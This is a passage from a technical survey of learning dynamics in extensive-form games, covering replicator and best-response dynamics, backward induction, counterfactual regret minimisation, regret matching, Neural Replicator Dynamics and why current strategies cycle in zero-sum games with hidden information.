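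One can instead ask whether a whole set of equilibria attracts nearby paths. Equilibria that share a path of play and differ only at unreached decisions form a component, as the stay-out equilibria do, with *f* anywhere from one half to 1. *On the Evolutionary Selection of Nash Equilibrium Components* (Balkenborg and Schlag, 2001) proves for certain selection dynamics that a closed, connected set of rest points must be a strict equilibrium set if it attracts nearby paths and contains a pure strategy combination. In a strict equilibrium set, a player who switches to any other best response stays inside the set.

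The stay-out component fails this test because the entrant is willing to enter at *f* = ½, and entering leaves the component. Paths that start near the component can also leave it. If *f* starts at 0.51, an initial entry probability of only 0.001 exceeds the limit of 0.0004, and play moves to entry and accommodation.

### When replicator paths follow backward induction

In an early version of *The Dynamic (In)Stability of Backwards Induction*, Schlag and Cressman studied the replicator dynamics in generic games of perfect information. If all strategies are present at the start, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. At most one component of Nash equilibria can attract all nearby trajectories that start with every strategy present, and play in that component follows the backward-induction path. Such a component always exists if no path through the tree has more than three consecutive decisions.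 They also gave a longer game in which some trajectories start near the backward-induction component, leave and never return.

Cressman and Schlag (1998) studied whether play stabilises at the subgame-perfect outcome when rare mutations slightly change the proportion of each strategy. This is guaranteed only in games with two players, two actions at each decision and at most three decisions in a row. In some more complex games, the process doesn't select between the subgame-perfect outcome and other Nash outcomes.

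In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Backward induction has the first player take immediately. Ponti (2000), in *Cycles of Learning in the Centipede Game*, proved that play converges to this solution under every continuous-time dynamic in which strategies with higher payoffs grow faster. But Ponti also found that the solution is unstable, and more so the longer the game. Once the first player takes immediately, later decisions don't affect payoffs, so small disturbances there can add up until the first player again does better by passing.

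The analysis is simpler when play reaches every decision. *Dynamic Stability in Symmetric Extensive Form Games* (Cressman 1998) examines certain symmetric games that split into subgames, and calls an equilibrium pervasive if it reaches all of them. Such an equilibrium attracts nearby replicator paths if and only if it can be built backwards from attracting pervasive equilibria of the subgames and of the shortened games that remain. Cressman's 2003 book *Evolutionary Dynamics and Extensive Form Games* treats the subject systematically, including games with chance moves and imperfect information.

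Under the best-response dynamics, strategies move towards a best response at a speed that doesn't depend on how much better it is. In the entry game, the incumbent's best response is to accommodate whenever *e* is positive, so *f* falls as 0.9e^(−*t*) and passes one half at time 0.59. By then *e* has dropped only to 0.056, and it then rises towards 1.

*Convergence of best-response dynamics in extensive-form games* (Xu, 2016) proves that in generic games of perfect information, every path of best-response dynamics converges to a component of Nash equilibria. If no player moves more than once in any play of the game, every path that starts with all strategies present converges to the backward-induction strategies, even if players only approximately best-respond. If players instead update their beliefs only from the moves they observe, Xu shows that play converges to self-confirming equilibria.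 In these equilibria, beliefs need to be right only about decisions that play reaches, so a mistaken belief about an unreached decision can last.

### Rare mutations in finite populations

The entry game changes in a finite population because mutations at an unreached decision can accumulate. If no entrant enters, an incumbent who would accommodate does as well as one who would fight, so the mix of incumbents drifts at random. Eventually more than half of them would accommodate. Entering then gives a higher payoff than staying out, and once entrants come in, selection favours accommodation. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction* (Hart, 1999; journal version 2002) opens with this example and the same payoffs.

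Hart's model has a separate population at each decision. Each period, one randomly chosen individual per population may change its action. With a fixed probability, selection switches it to an action that earns strictly more against the current populations, if there is one. With a small probability μ, it mutates to a random action. Hart calls a state evolutionarily stable if the process keeps spending a positive fraction of its time there as μ goes to zero. For populations of fixed size, Hart proved that only Nash equilibria can be stable and that the backward-induction equilibrium is always stable.

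Other equilibria can also be stable. In one of Hart's games, Player 1 can stop, which pays the three players (4, 0, 0), or pass. Player 2 can then stop for (5, 9, 0) or pass to Player 3, who chooses between (0, 10, 10) and (0, 0, 0). By backward induction, Player 3 chooses (0, 10, 10), Player 2 passes, and Player 1 stops. The last two populations then drift because their decisions are never reached.

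If fewer than a fifth of the second population would still pass, the first population switches from stopping to continuing. The second population should then return to passing only if at least nine tenths of the third would take the 10. If that share has drifted lower, stopping for a sure 9 is better. The whole second population may switch to stopping before the third recovers, and then play no longer reaches Player 3. The process can spend a positive share of its time at this equilibrium.

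Large populations remove the problem because mutants last longer in them. In a population of size *m*, a mutant waits about *m* periods, on average, before the process picks it again. Until then it keeps sending play to the next decision, so selection acts there. At a decision one step off the path, selection outweighs mutation by a factor proportional to *m*. This argument doesn't cover decisions further away, which are reached only when there are mutants at several places at once, and Hart's proof handles those more carefully.

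Hart's main theorem concerns the limit as μ goes to zero and the populations grow, with μ*m staying above some positive constant. In this limit, nearly all individuals at every decision, reached or not, play their backward-induction action nearly all the time. Gorodeisky (2003) showed in *Evolutionary Stability for Large Populations* that the condition on μ*m is unnecessary.

*An Evolutionary Analysis of Backward and Forward Induction* (Nöldeke and Samuelson, 1992; published 1993) reached less favourable conclusions with a related model. It calls an outcome locally stable if learning eventually leads back to it from nearby. If each player moves at most once on any path, every locally stable outcome is subgame-perfect. But many games have no locally stable outcome, and the process then keeps moving among several outcomes. Hart's explanation for the difference is that Nöldeke and Samuelson's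 individuals also hold beliefs about what happens at every decision, and these beliefs can drift too.

### Noise on both sides

Selection in Hart's model is as likely to act on a tiny advantage as on a large one. In the replicator dynamics, selection weakens as the decision is reached less often, so adding noise need not lead to the subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) shows this for the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers part of a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses, with both getting nothing if the responder refuses.

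In their simulations, players divided a sum of 40, and offers ranged from 1 to 40. Responders differed in the smallest offer they would accept, and both populations started evenly spread over their strategies. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the proposer offers 1 and the responder accepts. Without noise, play converged to an offer of 9. Gale and colleagues then replaced a small fraction of each population's learning with random choices. The table gives the most common offer after play settled.

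| Proposers' noise | Responders' noise 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

The outcome depends mainly on the ratio of the two noise levels. Noise among proposers keeps producing low offers, which tends to reduce the share of responders who refuse them, while noise among responders keeps reintroducing those refusals.

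They worked out the critical ratio of responders' noise to proposers' noise exactly for a version with two offers. A high offer gives both players 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if accepted, and both get nothing if it is refused. A low offer earns the proposer no more than a high one if responders would refuse at least a third of low offers, and random choice by responders pushes the refusal rate towards one half. If the responders' noise is more than 3 + 2√2 ≈ 5.8 times the proposers', a second attractor survives as both noise levels go to zero, in which nearly all proposers make high offers and responders would refuse between 41% and 50% of low ones. Below that ratio, only the subgame-perfect outcome survives.

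Gale and colleagues argue that responders will be noisier, because a mistaken plan for low offers barely lowers their payoff when hardly anyone makes such offers. Their two-offer game has the same structure as the entry game, but the outcome also depends on the payoffs. In the entry game, the incumbent must fight at least half the time to keep entrants out. Random choice pulls *f* down to one half, and selection always pushes it a little lower, so the threat collapses at any noise ratio. It could survive only if the incumbent's random choices favoured fighting.

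### Trembles and perfect equilibrium

Selten proposed in 1975 to judge equilibria by what happens when players make small mistakes, or trembles. In a perturbed game, each player must choose every action with at least some small probability ε. An extensive-form perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of perturbed games as ε goes to zero. In the entry game with ε below one half, the entrant must sometimes enter, so the incumbent fights with only the minimum probability ε. The entrant then enters with the maximum probability 1 − ε, so the empty threat to fight no longer deters entry.

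Trembles constrain play at every information set, even in games like Kuhn poker where subgame perfection adds no constraint. In two-player zero-sum games they don't change the value of the game, but they matter when an opponent's mistake leads to a decision that equilibrium play never reaches.

Trembles restore only weak pressure on a counterfactual learner. If the entrant must enter at least 1% of the time, the incumbent's score gap in the entry game keeps falling at a rate of at least about 0.01. The probability of fighting then takes a little over 200 units of time to fall from *f* = 0.9 to below one half, compared with 2.2 under the averaged signal. Deeper in a tree, the reach probability can be as small as ε^*k* after *k* moves, where ε is the minimum probability of each move.

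Several algorithms find equilibria of perturbed zero-sum games without averaging. *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2022) proved that the current strategies of a regularised version of CFR converge in such games, but did not give a rate. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) adds a penalty to the perturbed game and solves it with optimistic mirror descent, applied recursively through the tree. In poker-like games, this method's average regret across information sets was orders of magnitude lower than CFR's.

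Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, addressed the slow learning. Their algorithm learns from accumulated counterfactual values and penalizes moving away from a reference strategy, which it resets at intervals. To check progress, it divides each counterfactual regret by the opponents' reach probability, which gives the averaged advantage. When the largest averaged advantage across all information sets falls below a threshold, the algorithm treats play as good enough even in the unlikely parts of the tree, and reduces both ε and the threshold.

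For a fixed ε, Ren and colleagues prove that the current strategies converge to an equilibrium of the perturbed game. The strict guarantee requires infinitely many iterations between resets of the reference strategy, while their experiments used between 1 and 200. With ε fixed at 0.1, regret at the information sets fell quickly, but the strategies remained easy to exploit in the original game. With ε at 0.001, learning was slow, and in a three-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, regret did not fall. The adaptive version did well on both regret and exploitability.

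It was also fast in Liar's Dice, where players make rising claims about hidden dice. Ren and colleagues attribute this to a strict equilibrium. But in the six-sided version, the first player has six possible rolls and 12 possible opening bids, so a pure strategy leaves at least six of those bids unused. The second player can change their replies to the unused bids without lowering their payoff, so the equilibrium can't be strict in the usual sense.

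## Convergence of the average strategy: regret at each information set

In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies approach equilibrium if both players keep their regret low. On a game tree, they can do this by running a small, separate learner at each information set.

### The folk theorem

In a game tree, player *i*'s regret after *T* rounds is

$$R_i(T) = \max_{\pi_i'} \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^t) - V_i(\pi^t)\big].$$

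Write *V* for Player 1's payoff, so that Player 2's is −*V*. When we add the two regrets, the payoffs that the players actually earned cancel:

$$R_1(T)+R_2(T) = \max_{\pi_1'}\sum_t V(\pi_1',\pi_2^t) - \min_{\pi_2'}\sum_t V(\pi_1^t,\pi_2').$$

A strategy earns the same in total against the opponent's *T* strategies, one after the other, as it earns in *T* rounds against their average. With bars for the averages, dividing by *T* gives

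$$\frac{R_1(T)+R_2(T)}{T} = \max_{\pi_1'}V(\pi_1',\bar\pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'}V(\bar\pi_1,\pi_2') = \mathrm{NashConv}(\bar\pi).$$

This is the folk theorem, and Farina's *Learning in games* (2024) gives essentially this proof. If each player's regret per round is at most ε, the average strategies have a NashConv of at most 2ε, however the players chose their strategies.

The theorem does require both regrets to be computed from the same pairs of strategies. Many programs update the players in turn, so that Player 2 responds to Player 1's new strategy. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) gives an example where the theorem's conclusion then fails. Two players each pick 0 or 1, and Player 2 pays Player 1 one unit if both pick 1. Both play 0 in even rounds and 1 in odd rounds. Player 1 earns 1 in half the rounds, as much as always playing 1 would earn. Player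 2's regret is computed using Player 1's next choice, which is always the opposite of Player 2's current one, so in that calculation Player 2 never pays. Both regrets are zero, but both average strategies are fifty-fifty, and each player could gain 0.25 by switching.

Burch and colleagues repaired the theorem by subtracting a correction from the bound. The correction is the average amount that Player 1's updates raise Player 1's payoff before Player 2 responds. In the example it is −0.5, which accounts for the whole error. If updates never lower the payoff, the correction cannot loosen the bound, and they proved that updates never do so for the main algorithms in use. The same is true of exponential weights with a constant step size. At each information set, the update shifts probability towards actions with higher counterfactual advantages, so every term in the formula for the gain from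 a change of strategy is at least zero.

### Why the average needs the player's own reach

The proof requires an average strategy that reaches every outcome as often as the past strategies did on average. For this, we have to average the weights of whole sequences of actions. Dividing the average weight of a sequence that ends with *a* at *I* by the average weight of the sequence leading to *I* gives

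$$\bar\pi_i(a\mid I) = \frac{\sum_t \rho^{\pi_i^t}(I)\,\pi_i^t(a\mid I)}{\sum_t \rho^{\pi_i^t}(I)}.$$

Suppose Player 1 in Kuhn poker holds the Queen. For 50 rounds, Player 1 checks 90% of the time and, after checking, calls a bet 20% of the time. For the next 50, Player 1 checks 10% of the time and calls 80% of the time. The plan to check and then call a bet has probability 0.18 in the first half and 0.08 in the second, or 0.13 on average. The formula gives a checking rate of 50% and a calling rate of 26%, whose product is 0.13. A plain average of the calling rates would be 50%, which would give the plan a probability of 0.25.

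The average therefore weights each round by the player's own reach probability, while the scores weight it by everyone else's. If the player's own probability of reaching an information set is zero in some round, that round adds nothing to the average strategy there, but it can still change the scores.

### From the whole game to one decision

CFR replaces the regret of the whole game with a separate regret at each information set:

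$$R_I(T) = \max_a \sum_t A_i^{c,t}(I,a).$$

This is the regret of a learner that chooses only the action at *I* and receives counterfactual values as payoffs. By the identity for the gain from a change of strategy, the regret against a fixed strategy is a weighted sum of accumulated counterfactual advantages. Replacing the fixed strategy's choice at each set with the best action there can only increase the sum, so

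$$R_i(T) \le \max_{\pi_i'}\sum_I \rho^{\pi_i'}(I)\,R_I(T) \le \sum_I \max\{0, R_I(T)\}.$$

The second step holds because reach probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A local regret can be negative, because a learner who adapts can do better than any fixed action. Negative regret at one information set can't offset positive regret at another, since the comparison strategy may never reach the first set. Zinkevich and colleagues proved the bound on the right. If every local regret grows more slowly than *T*, so does each player's total regret, and the folk theorem then implies that the average strategy converges.

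Farina (2021), in *Regret circuits and the Counterfactual Regret Minimization (CFR) paradigm*, derives the bound by building up the tree with two rules. When a player observes something, such as a card, the regrets of the parts of the game that follow add up. When the player chooses an action, the regret is at most the local regret plus the largest regret among the branches. If the player chooses among ten large branches, the bound therefore includes only the largest of their regrets, while the simple sum includes all ten.

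*Learning in extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) illustrates the procedure with Player 1 in Kuhn poker, who needs six learners, one for each information set. In each round, every learner supplies a distribution over its two actions. The program then goes through the tree from the final nodes upwards, computes the counterfactual value of each action, and passes it to the learner for that information set. It also multiplies each action's current probability by the player's own reach probability and adds the result to a second running total, from which it computes the average strategy at the end.

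### Exponential weights and a worked bound

CFR works with any local learner that has low regret. Hedge, the discrete form of the replicator dynamics, is one choice. Hennes and colleagues give the resulting bound for a player with *N* information sets, payoff range Δ, and at most |*A*| actions at each set, who uses the step size √(2 ln|*A*| / *T*):

$$R_i(T) \le N\,\Delta\,\sqrt{2\ln|A|\;T}.$$

Each set contributes at most Δ√(2 ln|*A*| *T*), and there are *N* of them. (The paper then uses this total as the distance from equilibrium. That omits the division by *T*, and the gain available to one player is bounded by the sum of both players' average regrets, not by the larger one.)

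In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two actions, and payoffs run from −2 to 2, so the range is 4. For both players together,

$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\bar\pi) \le \frac{2\times 6\times 4\times\sqrt{2\ln 2}}{\sqrt T} \approx \frac{56.5}{\sqrt T}.$$

The bound therefore guarantees a NashConv of 0.01 after about 32 million rounds, and 0.001 after about 3.2 billion. Random play has a NashConv of 11/12, so for the first 3,800 rounds the bound guarantees nothing better than random play.

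Lanctot's experiments with the sequence-form replicator, which has the same continuous-time limit, converged much faster than the bound guarantees. NashConv was 0.171 at round 200, where the bound is about 4, and below 0.001 by round 100,000, where the bound is 0.18. The two rules differ when steps are finite, so the comparison is imperfect, but the gap is so large that the bound probably does not describe typical behaviour.

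One reason for the gap is that the bound uses the full payoff range at every information set, although counterfactual values are weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent play to reach that set. In Kuhn poker, chance deals a player each card one time in three, so the range at each set is at most 4/3. This reduces the bound by a factor of 3 and the number of rounds it requires by a factor of 9, to about 3.5 million. Zinkevich and colleagues use the structure of poker to show that their bound doesn't depend on how finely a program divides up the possible hands. The reason can be seen in Kuhn poker, where adding cards creates more information sets but makes each one less likely, and the probabilities still add up to 1.

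The bound also has to hold against an opponent who chooses each round's strategy to maximize regret. In self-play, the opponent is another learner whose strategy usually changes gradually.

Another problem is that the formula gives a very small step size. For 32 million rounds it is about 0.0002, so after the first round a player who started by betting with probability 0.5 would bet with probability 0.500013. Larger steps are normal in practice, but this guarantee doesn't cover them.

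### Regret matching as the local learner

Most CFR programs use regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. It adds up the same counterfactual advantages, ignores the negative totals, and plays each remaining action with probability proportional to its total. If no total is positive, it plays all actions with equal probability.

The table shows Player 1's first update in Kuhn poker when both players start at random. For Hedge, the step size is 1.

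| Card and decision | Action | Counterfactual advantage | New probability, Hedge | New probability, regret matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any card, opening move | bet | 1/8 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Jack, facing a bet | call | −1/12 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Queen, facing a bet | call | 1/12 | 0.54 | 1 |
| King, facing a bet | call | 1/4 | 0.62 | 1 |

Regret matching switches immediately to a pure strategy here, because with two actions only one can have positive total regret after the first round. It can set an action's probability to exactly zero and make it positive again later, while Hedge keeps every probability positive.

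Hedge can accumulate plain values, but regret matching needs advantages, because adding the same number to every total changes which ones are positive.

The biggest practical difference is that regret matching has no step size and is scale-invariant, so multiplying all payoffs by a constant doesn't change its strategies. This helps on a game tree, where chance may lead to one information set with probability 1/1000 and to another with certainty. Hedge with a single step size would then learn 1,000 times more slowly at the first set for the same averaged advantage. This fixed factor doesn't affect regret matching, which still gives more weight to rounds in which the opponent is more likely to let play reach the set.

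The worst-case bound is no better than Hedge's. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that average regret is at most *N*Δ√|*A*|/√*T*. For Kuhn poker, this guarantees a NashConv of 0.01 after about 46 million rounds. The gap widens with more actions, since the factor √|*A*| grows much faster than the √(2 ln|*A*|) in Hedge's bound.

Zinkevich and colleagues' simplified Texas hold'em had about 57 million information sets. They ran the card-sampling version of their algorithm for two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors. A best response within the simplified game could then win 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. Their general bound, which applies to the version without sampling, would be about 1,100 times the payoff range after two billion rounds. Across three sizes of the game, the number of rounds needed for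 a given accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the number of information sets, consistent with their more detailed analysis of the sampled version.

A later variant, regret matching+, resets negative totals to zero after each round. If an action's total is −500, ordinary regret matching can't play it until the total rises above zero (unless every other total is also negative or zero). Regret matching+ can play it as soon as it does better than current play. CFR+ combines this rule with updating the players in turn and an average that gives round *t* a weight proportional to *t*. According to Burch and colleagues, researchers used CFR+ to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em.

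In *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026) explain the speed of these methods by comparing them to gradient ascent. The step size is roughly the inverse of the length of the accumulated regret vector, so it adjusts to the payoffs at each information set. Predictive regret matching+, the fastest variant in most practical tests, also predicts the next round's regrets. But its average strategy can converge as slowly as 1/√*T*, even in a one-move game with three actions per player. The regret vector can become shorter, which makes the steps larger and play less stable.

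Zhang and colleagues designed a version in which the vector never gets shorter, and proved that its average converges at the rate 1/*T*. In game trees, their proof requires an equilibrium in which each player's own moves lead to all of that player's decisions with positive probability. Kuhn poker has one, because Player 1 can check every card some of the time. The constant in front of 1/*T* depends on the game, including how small those probabilities are. In their tests on poker, Liar's Dice, Goofspiel and Battleship, no single algorithm was best everywhere. (They also proved a slower rate for the best single round's strategies.)

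### Neural Replicator Dynamics

A table of scores is impossible in very large games, so researchers train a neural network that takes what the player can see and outputs one number per action, called a logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, so the logits play the role of scores. The standard training method, softmax policy gradient, changes the network's weights θ to raise the probabilities of actions with positive advantages. Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD), the algorithm of Hennes and colleagues, raises the logits instead:

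$$\begin{aligned}
\text{policy gradient:}\quad & \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi(a\mid I)\,A(I,a),\\
\text{NeuRD:}\quad & \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,y(I,a)\,A(I,a).
\end{aligned}$$

Here *y*(*I*, *a*) is the logit. The change takes one line of code. Hennes and colleagues derive the update by setting a target for each logit, equal to its current value plus η times the advantage, and taking one gradient step to reduce the squared distance between the network's output and the target.

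When each logit is a separate number in a table, NeuRD adds η*A*(*I*, *a*) to it, which is Hedge. Policy gradient adds η*π*(*a* | *I*)*A*(*I*, *a*), because the derivative of the softmax includes the action's probability. Suppose an action has probability 0.001 and starts earning 1 more than the only alternative. NeuRD closes the gap between the logits by η per round, while policy gradient closes it by about 0.002η, which is 500 times slower. The common action's update is also small under policy gradient, because that action's payoff is almost equal to the average.

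The regret bound above applies to tabular NeuRD with counterfactual values. Policy gradient has no such guarantee, and its average strategy can fail to converge even in a one-move game. Hennes and colleagues tested this on a biased rock-paper-scissors in which rock wins ν units against scissors instead of 1. For ν = 3, the equilibrium strategy plays paper 60% of the time and rock and scissors 20% each. From 100 random starting points, NeuRD's average strategies kept approaching equilibrium, while policy gradient's stopped getting closer before reaching it.

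They then changed ν from 20 to 0 and back, every 1,000 iterations, without resetting the players. NeuRD's NashConv fell in each phase, while policy gradient's again levelled off. (The paper describes the equilibrium in the middle phase as central. With the payoffs it prints, that would need ν = 1, and at ν = 0 no equilibrium uses paper.)

They ran both rules in Leduc poker with tables and counterfactual values, updated the players in turn, and tried nine step sizes between 0.5 and 4. NeuRD's average strategy approached equilibrium faster and got closer to it. This is the cleanest of the game-tree comparisons because the two programs differed only in the extra probability factor.

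The last tests used neural networks with two layers of 128 units on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, and a five-card version of Goofspiel with hidden bids and 2,124 information sets. To make the task harder, Hennes and colleagues reversed the sign of all payoffs every 330,000 learning steps. Over 40 random initialisations per game, NeuRD converged faster than policy gradient, reached a lower final NashConv in all three games, and was less sensitive to the strength of an added entropy penalty. These runs don't test the theorem about averages, because Hennes and colleagues measured the current strategy and used sampled games with a learned critic. They also don't show how NeuRD compares with regret matching.

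### Averaging with a neural network

With tables, computing the average strategy requires storing one extra number per action at each information set, a running total of the action's reach-weighted probability. A network has no separate entry for each information set, so it can't keep these totals. The usual workarounds are to store snapshots of the network or to train a network to imitate the past strategies, and both have to reproduce the reach weights.

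In principle, a player with stored networks can do this by drawing one past network at random before the game and using it until the end. Networks that often play towards a decision then make that decision more often, which gives the correct weights. Drawing a new network at every decision would give the plain average.

Imitation is harder to get right because an information set appears in recorded self-play in proportion to the player's own reach times everyone else's. Suppose the player's own reach is the same in two rounds, but the opponent's reach is 0.5 in the first and 0.05 in the second. The first round then gets ten times the weight of the second, although the two should count equally. The program has to correct for this or collect its data differently.

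Hennes and colleagues avoided averaging in their network experiments because of its complexity. Instead, they added an entropy term to the action values, a method that Perolat and colleagues had developed to make the current strategy itself converge.

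## Why the current strategy cycles in games with hidden information

In a zero-sum game, the average strategies of two low-regret players approach equilibrium, but their current strategies can cycle forever, as they do in matching pennies. Perolat and colleagues proved in 2020 that this also happens on game trees when both players run FTRL in continuous time on accumulated counterfactual values. Their theorem requires a fully mixed equilibrium, one that gives positive probability to every action at every information set.

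A small game makes the proof easier to follow. Player 1 can quit, which pays both players 0, or put down a coin heads up or tails up. Player 2 sees that there is a coin but not which side is up, and names a side. Player 1 wins one unit if the named side matches the coin and loses one if it doesn't. In equilibrium, Player 2 names each side half the time, and Player 1 plays heads as often as tails. Player 1 can quit with any probability, so the game has many fully mixed equilibria.

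### A distance that never grows

The proof measures how far current play π is from a chosen equilibrium π*. With an entropy penalty, the distance is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_i \sum_I \rho^{\pi^*_i}(I) \sum_a \pi^*_i(a\mid I)\,\log\frac{\pi^*_i(a\mid I)}{\pi_i(a\mid I)}.$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the equilibrium strategy and the current one at a single information set. Each set has a fixed weight, the probability that the player's own equilibrium choices lead there. (Perolat and colleagues write *J* in terms of the scores, which also covers other penalties. For entropy, their version differs from this one by a constant.)

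Only the current strategy changes over time. Under the counterfactual signal, the logarithm of an action's probability changes at a rate equal to its counterfactual advantage, so

$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = -\sum_i \sum_I \rho^{\pi^*_i}(I) \sum_a \pi^*_i(a\mid I)\,A^c_i(I,a) = -\sum_i\big[V_i(\pi^*_i,\pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)\big].$$

The second step is the identity that *J* falls at a rate equal to the sum of the gains each player would get by switching to the equilibrium strategy while the others kept their current strategies.

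In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' payoffs from current play cancel. Each player's equilibrium strategy earns at least that player's value of the game against any opposing strategy. These two values sum to zero, so the total gain is never negative and *J* never grows.

If the equilibrium is fully mixed, every action is equally good against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, since otherwise a player would drop the worse ones. Any strategy therefore earns the value of the game against that equilibrium strategy, so the total gain is zero and *J* is constant.

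In the coin game, suppose Player 1 quits with probability 0.5, shows heads with probability 0.4 and shows tails with probability 0.1, while Player 2 names heads with probability 0.8. Player 1 then earns 0.18 on average and Player 2 loses 0.18. If either player alone switched to an equilibrium strategy, that player's average payoff would be 0, a change of −0.18 for Player 1 and +0.18 for Player 2.

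### Volume and the return

In the other half of the proof, Perolat and colleagues pick a reference action at each information set and track every other action's score relative to it. These score gaps determine the strategies.

In a one-move game, the gaps preserve volume because a player's payoffs depend only on what the others do. On a tree, the value of an action also depends on the player's own later choices, so a player's scores affect each other. But under perfect recall, play never returns to the same information set, so the strategy at *I* does not affect the opponents' probability of reaching *I* or what happens after each action there. This means a gap never directly affects its own rate of change. The rate at which volume expands is the sum of these direct effects, so it is zero.

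The gaps also stay bounded. Every divergence in *J* is nonnegative, and with a fully mixed equilibrium every weight is positive, so a constant *J* limits the divergence at each set. No action's probability can then get arbitrarily close to zero. By Poincaré's theorem, in the form that Flokas and colleagues state, almost every path therefore returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. (Perolat and colleagues conclude that all orbits are recurrent, but the theorem allows exceptions with zero total volume.)

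In the coin game, two quantities stay constant. The first is the product of the probabilities of heads and tails divided by the square of the probability of quitting. The second is the square of the quitting probability times *y*(1 − *y*), where *y* is the probability that Player 2 names heads. From the starting point above, *y* swings between about 0.15 and 0.85, and the quitting probability between 0.40 and 0.56.

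Best-iterate convergence also fails. *J* is constant along the path for every fully mixed equilibrium, so a path that starts away from all of these equilibria stays away from them. It also cannot approach an equilibrium on the boundary, so its NashConv stays above some positive level.

The theorem does not follow directly from the one-move version, because counterfactual replicator dynamics match replicator dynamics over whole plans only when a player's choices at different information sets are independent. In Kuhn poker, the distributions over a player's 64 plans form a 63-dimensional space, and the independent ones form a six-dimensional subset with zero volume. A result that holds for almost every starting point in the normal form could therefore fail at all the independent ones.

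### Monotone games

Perolat and colleagues prove their result for monotone games, a class that includes some games with more than two players. For two strategy profiles π and μ, let

$$\Omega_i(\pi,\mu) = \big[V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - V_i(\mu_i,\pi_{-i})\big] - \big[V_i(\pi_i,\mu_{-i}) - V_i(\mu_i,\mu_{-i})\big].$$

This is player *i*'s gain from switching from μ to π when the others play π, minus the gain from the same switch when the others play μ. A game is monotone if the sum of Ω over the players is never positive, for any pair of profiles. The derivative of *J* then splits into two parts:

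$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = \sum_i\big[V_i(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i}) - V_i(\pi^*)\big] + \sum_i \Omega_i(\pi,\pi^*).$$

The first part is never positive because π* is an equilibrium, and the second because the game is monotone.

Perolat and colleagues list three kinds of games that qualify:

- Two-player zero-sum games.
- Zero-sum polymatrix games, in which each pair of players has a zero-sum interaction and a player's payoff is the sum over the pairs.
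- Games in which each player's payoff is one term that depends only on the player's own strategy plus another that depends only on the others' strategies.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues had already proved recurrence for one-move polymatrix games. In their three-player version of matching pennies, play orbits a line of equilibria.

The third kind adds little. Suppose two players can each pay 1 to give the other 3. Neither should pay, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is pure and the theorem doesn't apply. If a game of this kind has a fully mixed equilibrium, neither player's choices affect their own payoff, so the strategies never change.

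Every two-player monotone game with fixed payoffs has the same incentives as some zero-sum game. Swapping Player 1's strategies between π and μ changes the sign of both Ω terms, so their sum can be nonpositive for every pair of profiles only if it is always zero. The two players' payoffs then add up to a term that depends only on Player 1's strategy plus a term that depends only on Player 2's. Subtracting from each player's payoff the term that only the opponent controls leaves both players' incentives unchanged and makes the game zero-sum.

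### What fails with the averaged signal

The proof needs the counterfactual weight in one step, where the local terms in the derivative of *J* add up to differences in whole-game payoffs. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, give the intuition that a local change affects the outcome only in proportion to the probability that the opponent's actions allow play to reach that part of the game. With the averaged signal, the terms lack this factor, so their sum is no longer a payoff difference.

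In the coin game, Player 1 quits half the time, so the averaged signal doubles Player 2's term. The gains become −0.18 and +0.36, and *J* falls at a rate of 0.18. If Player 2 named heads with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8, *J* would rise at the same rate, so the fall doesn't mean that play is converging. Under the averaged signal, quitting no longer slows Player 2 down, so Player 1's choice between heads and tails and Player 2's guess follow the ordinary matching pennies equations. The players still cycle, on a slightly different loop.

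The volume argument still holds, because dividing by the opponents' reach probability doesn't make the update at *I* depend on the strategy at *I*. The same is true of the trajectory signal. So, as in one-move games, with softmax and fixed payoffs the current strategies almost never converge to any given fully mixed equilibrium, whichever signal the players use.

This leaves open whether the gaps stay bounded under the averaged signal. If they do, almost every path is recurrent; otherwise, play could drift towards the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. Liu and colleagues don't settle this, because they prove convergence for the other signals in a game with an added penalty and forced exploration.

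Multiplying each term of *J* by the missing factor repairs the proof for games in which the opponents' choices never affect which information sets a player reaches. An example is a game where everyone gets a private card and then moves once at the same time. The factor is constant in these games because it comes from chance alone.

In other games, we can multiply each term by the opponents' reach probability at equilibrium. The remaining error is a sum of products of three differences from equilibrium: in the reach probability, the strategy, and the action payoffs, which all equal one another at a fully mixed equilibrium. Halving the distance to equilibrium therefore divides this error by about eight. Close to a fully mixed equilibrium, players who use the averaged signal should circle for a long time before any drift becomes noticeable, but the calculation doesn't give the drift's direction.

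### Games without a fully mixed equilibrium

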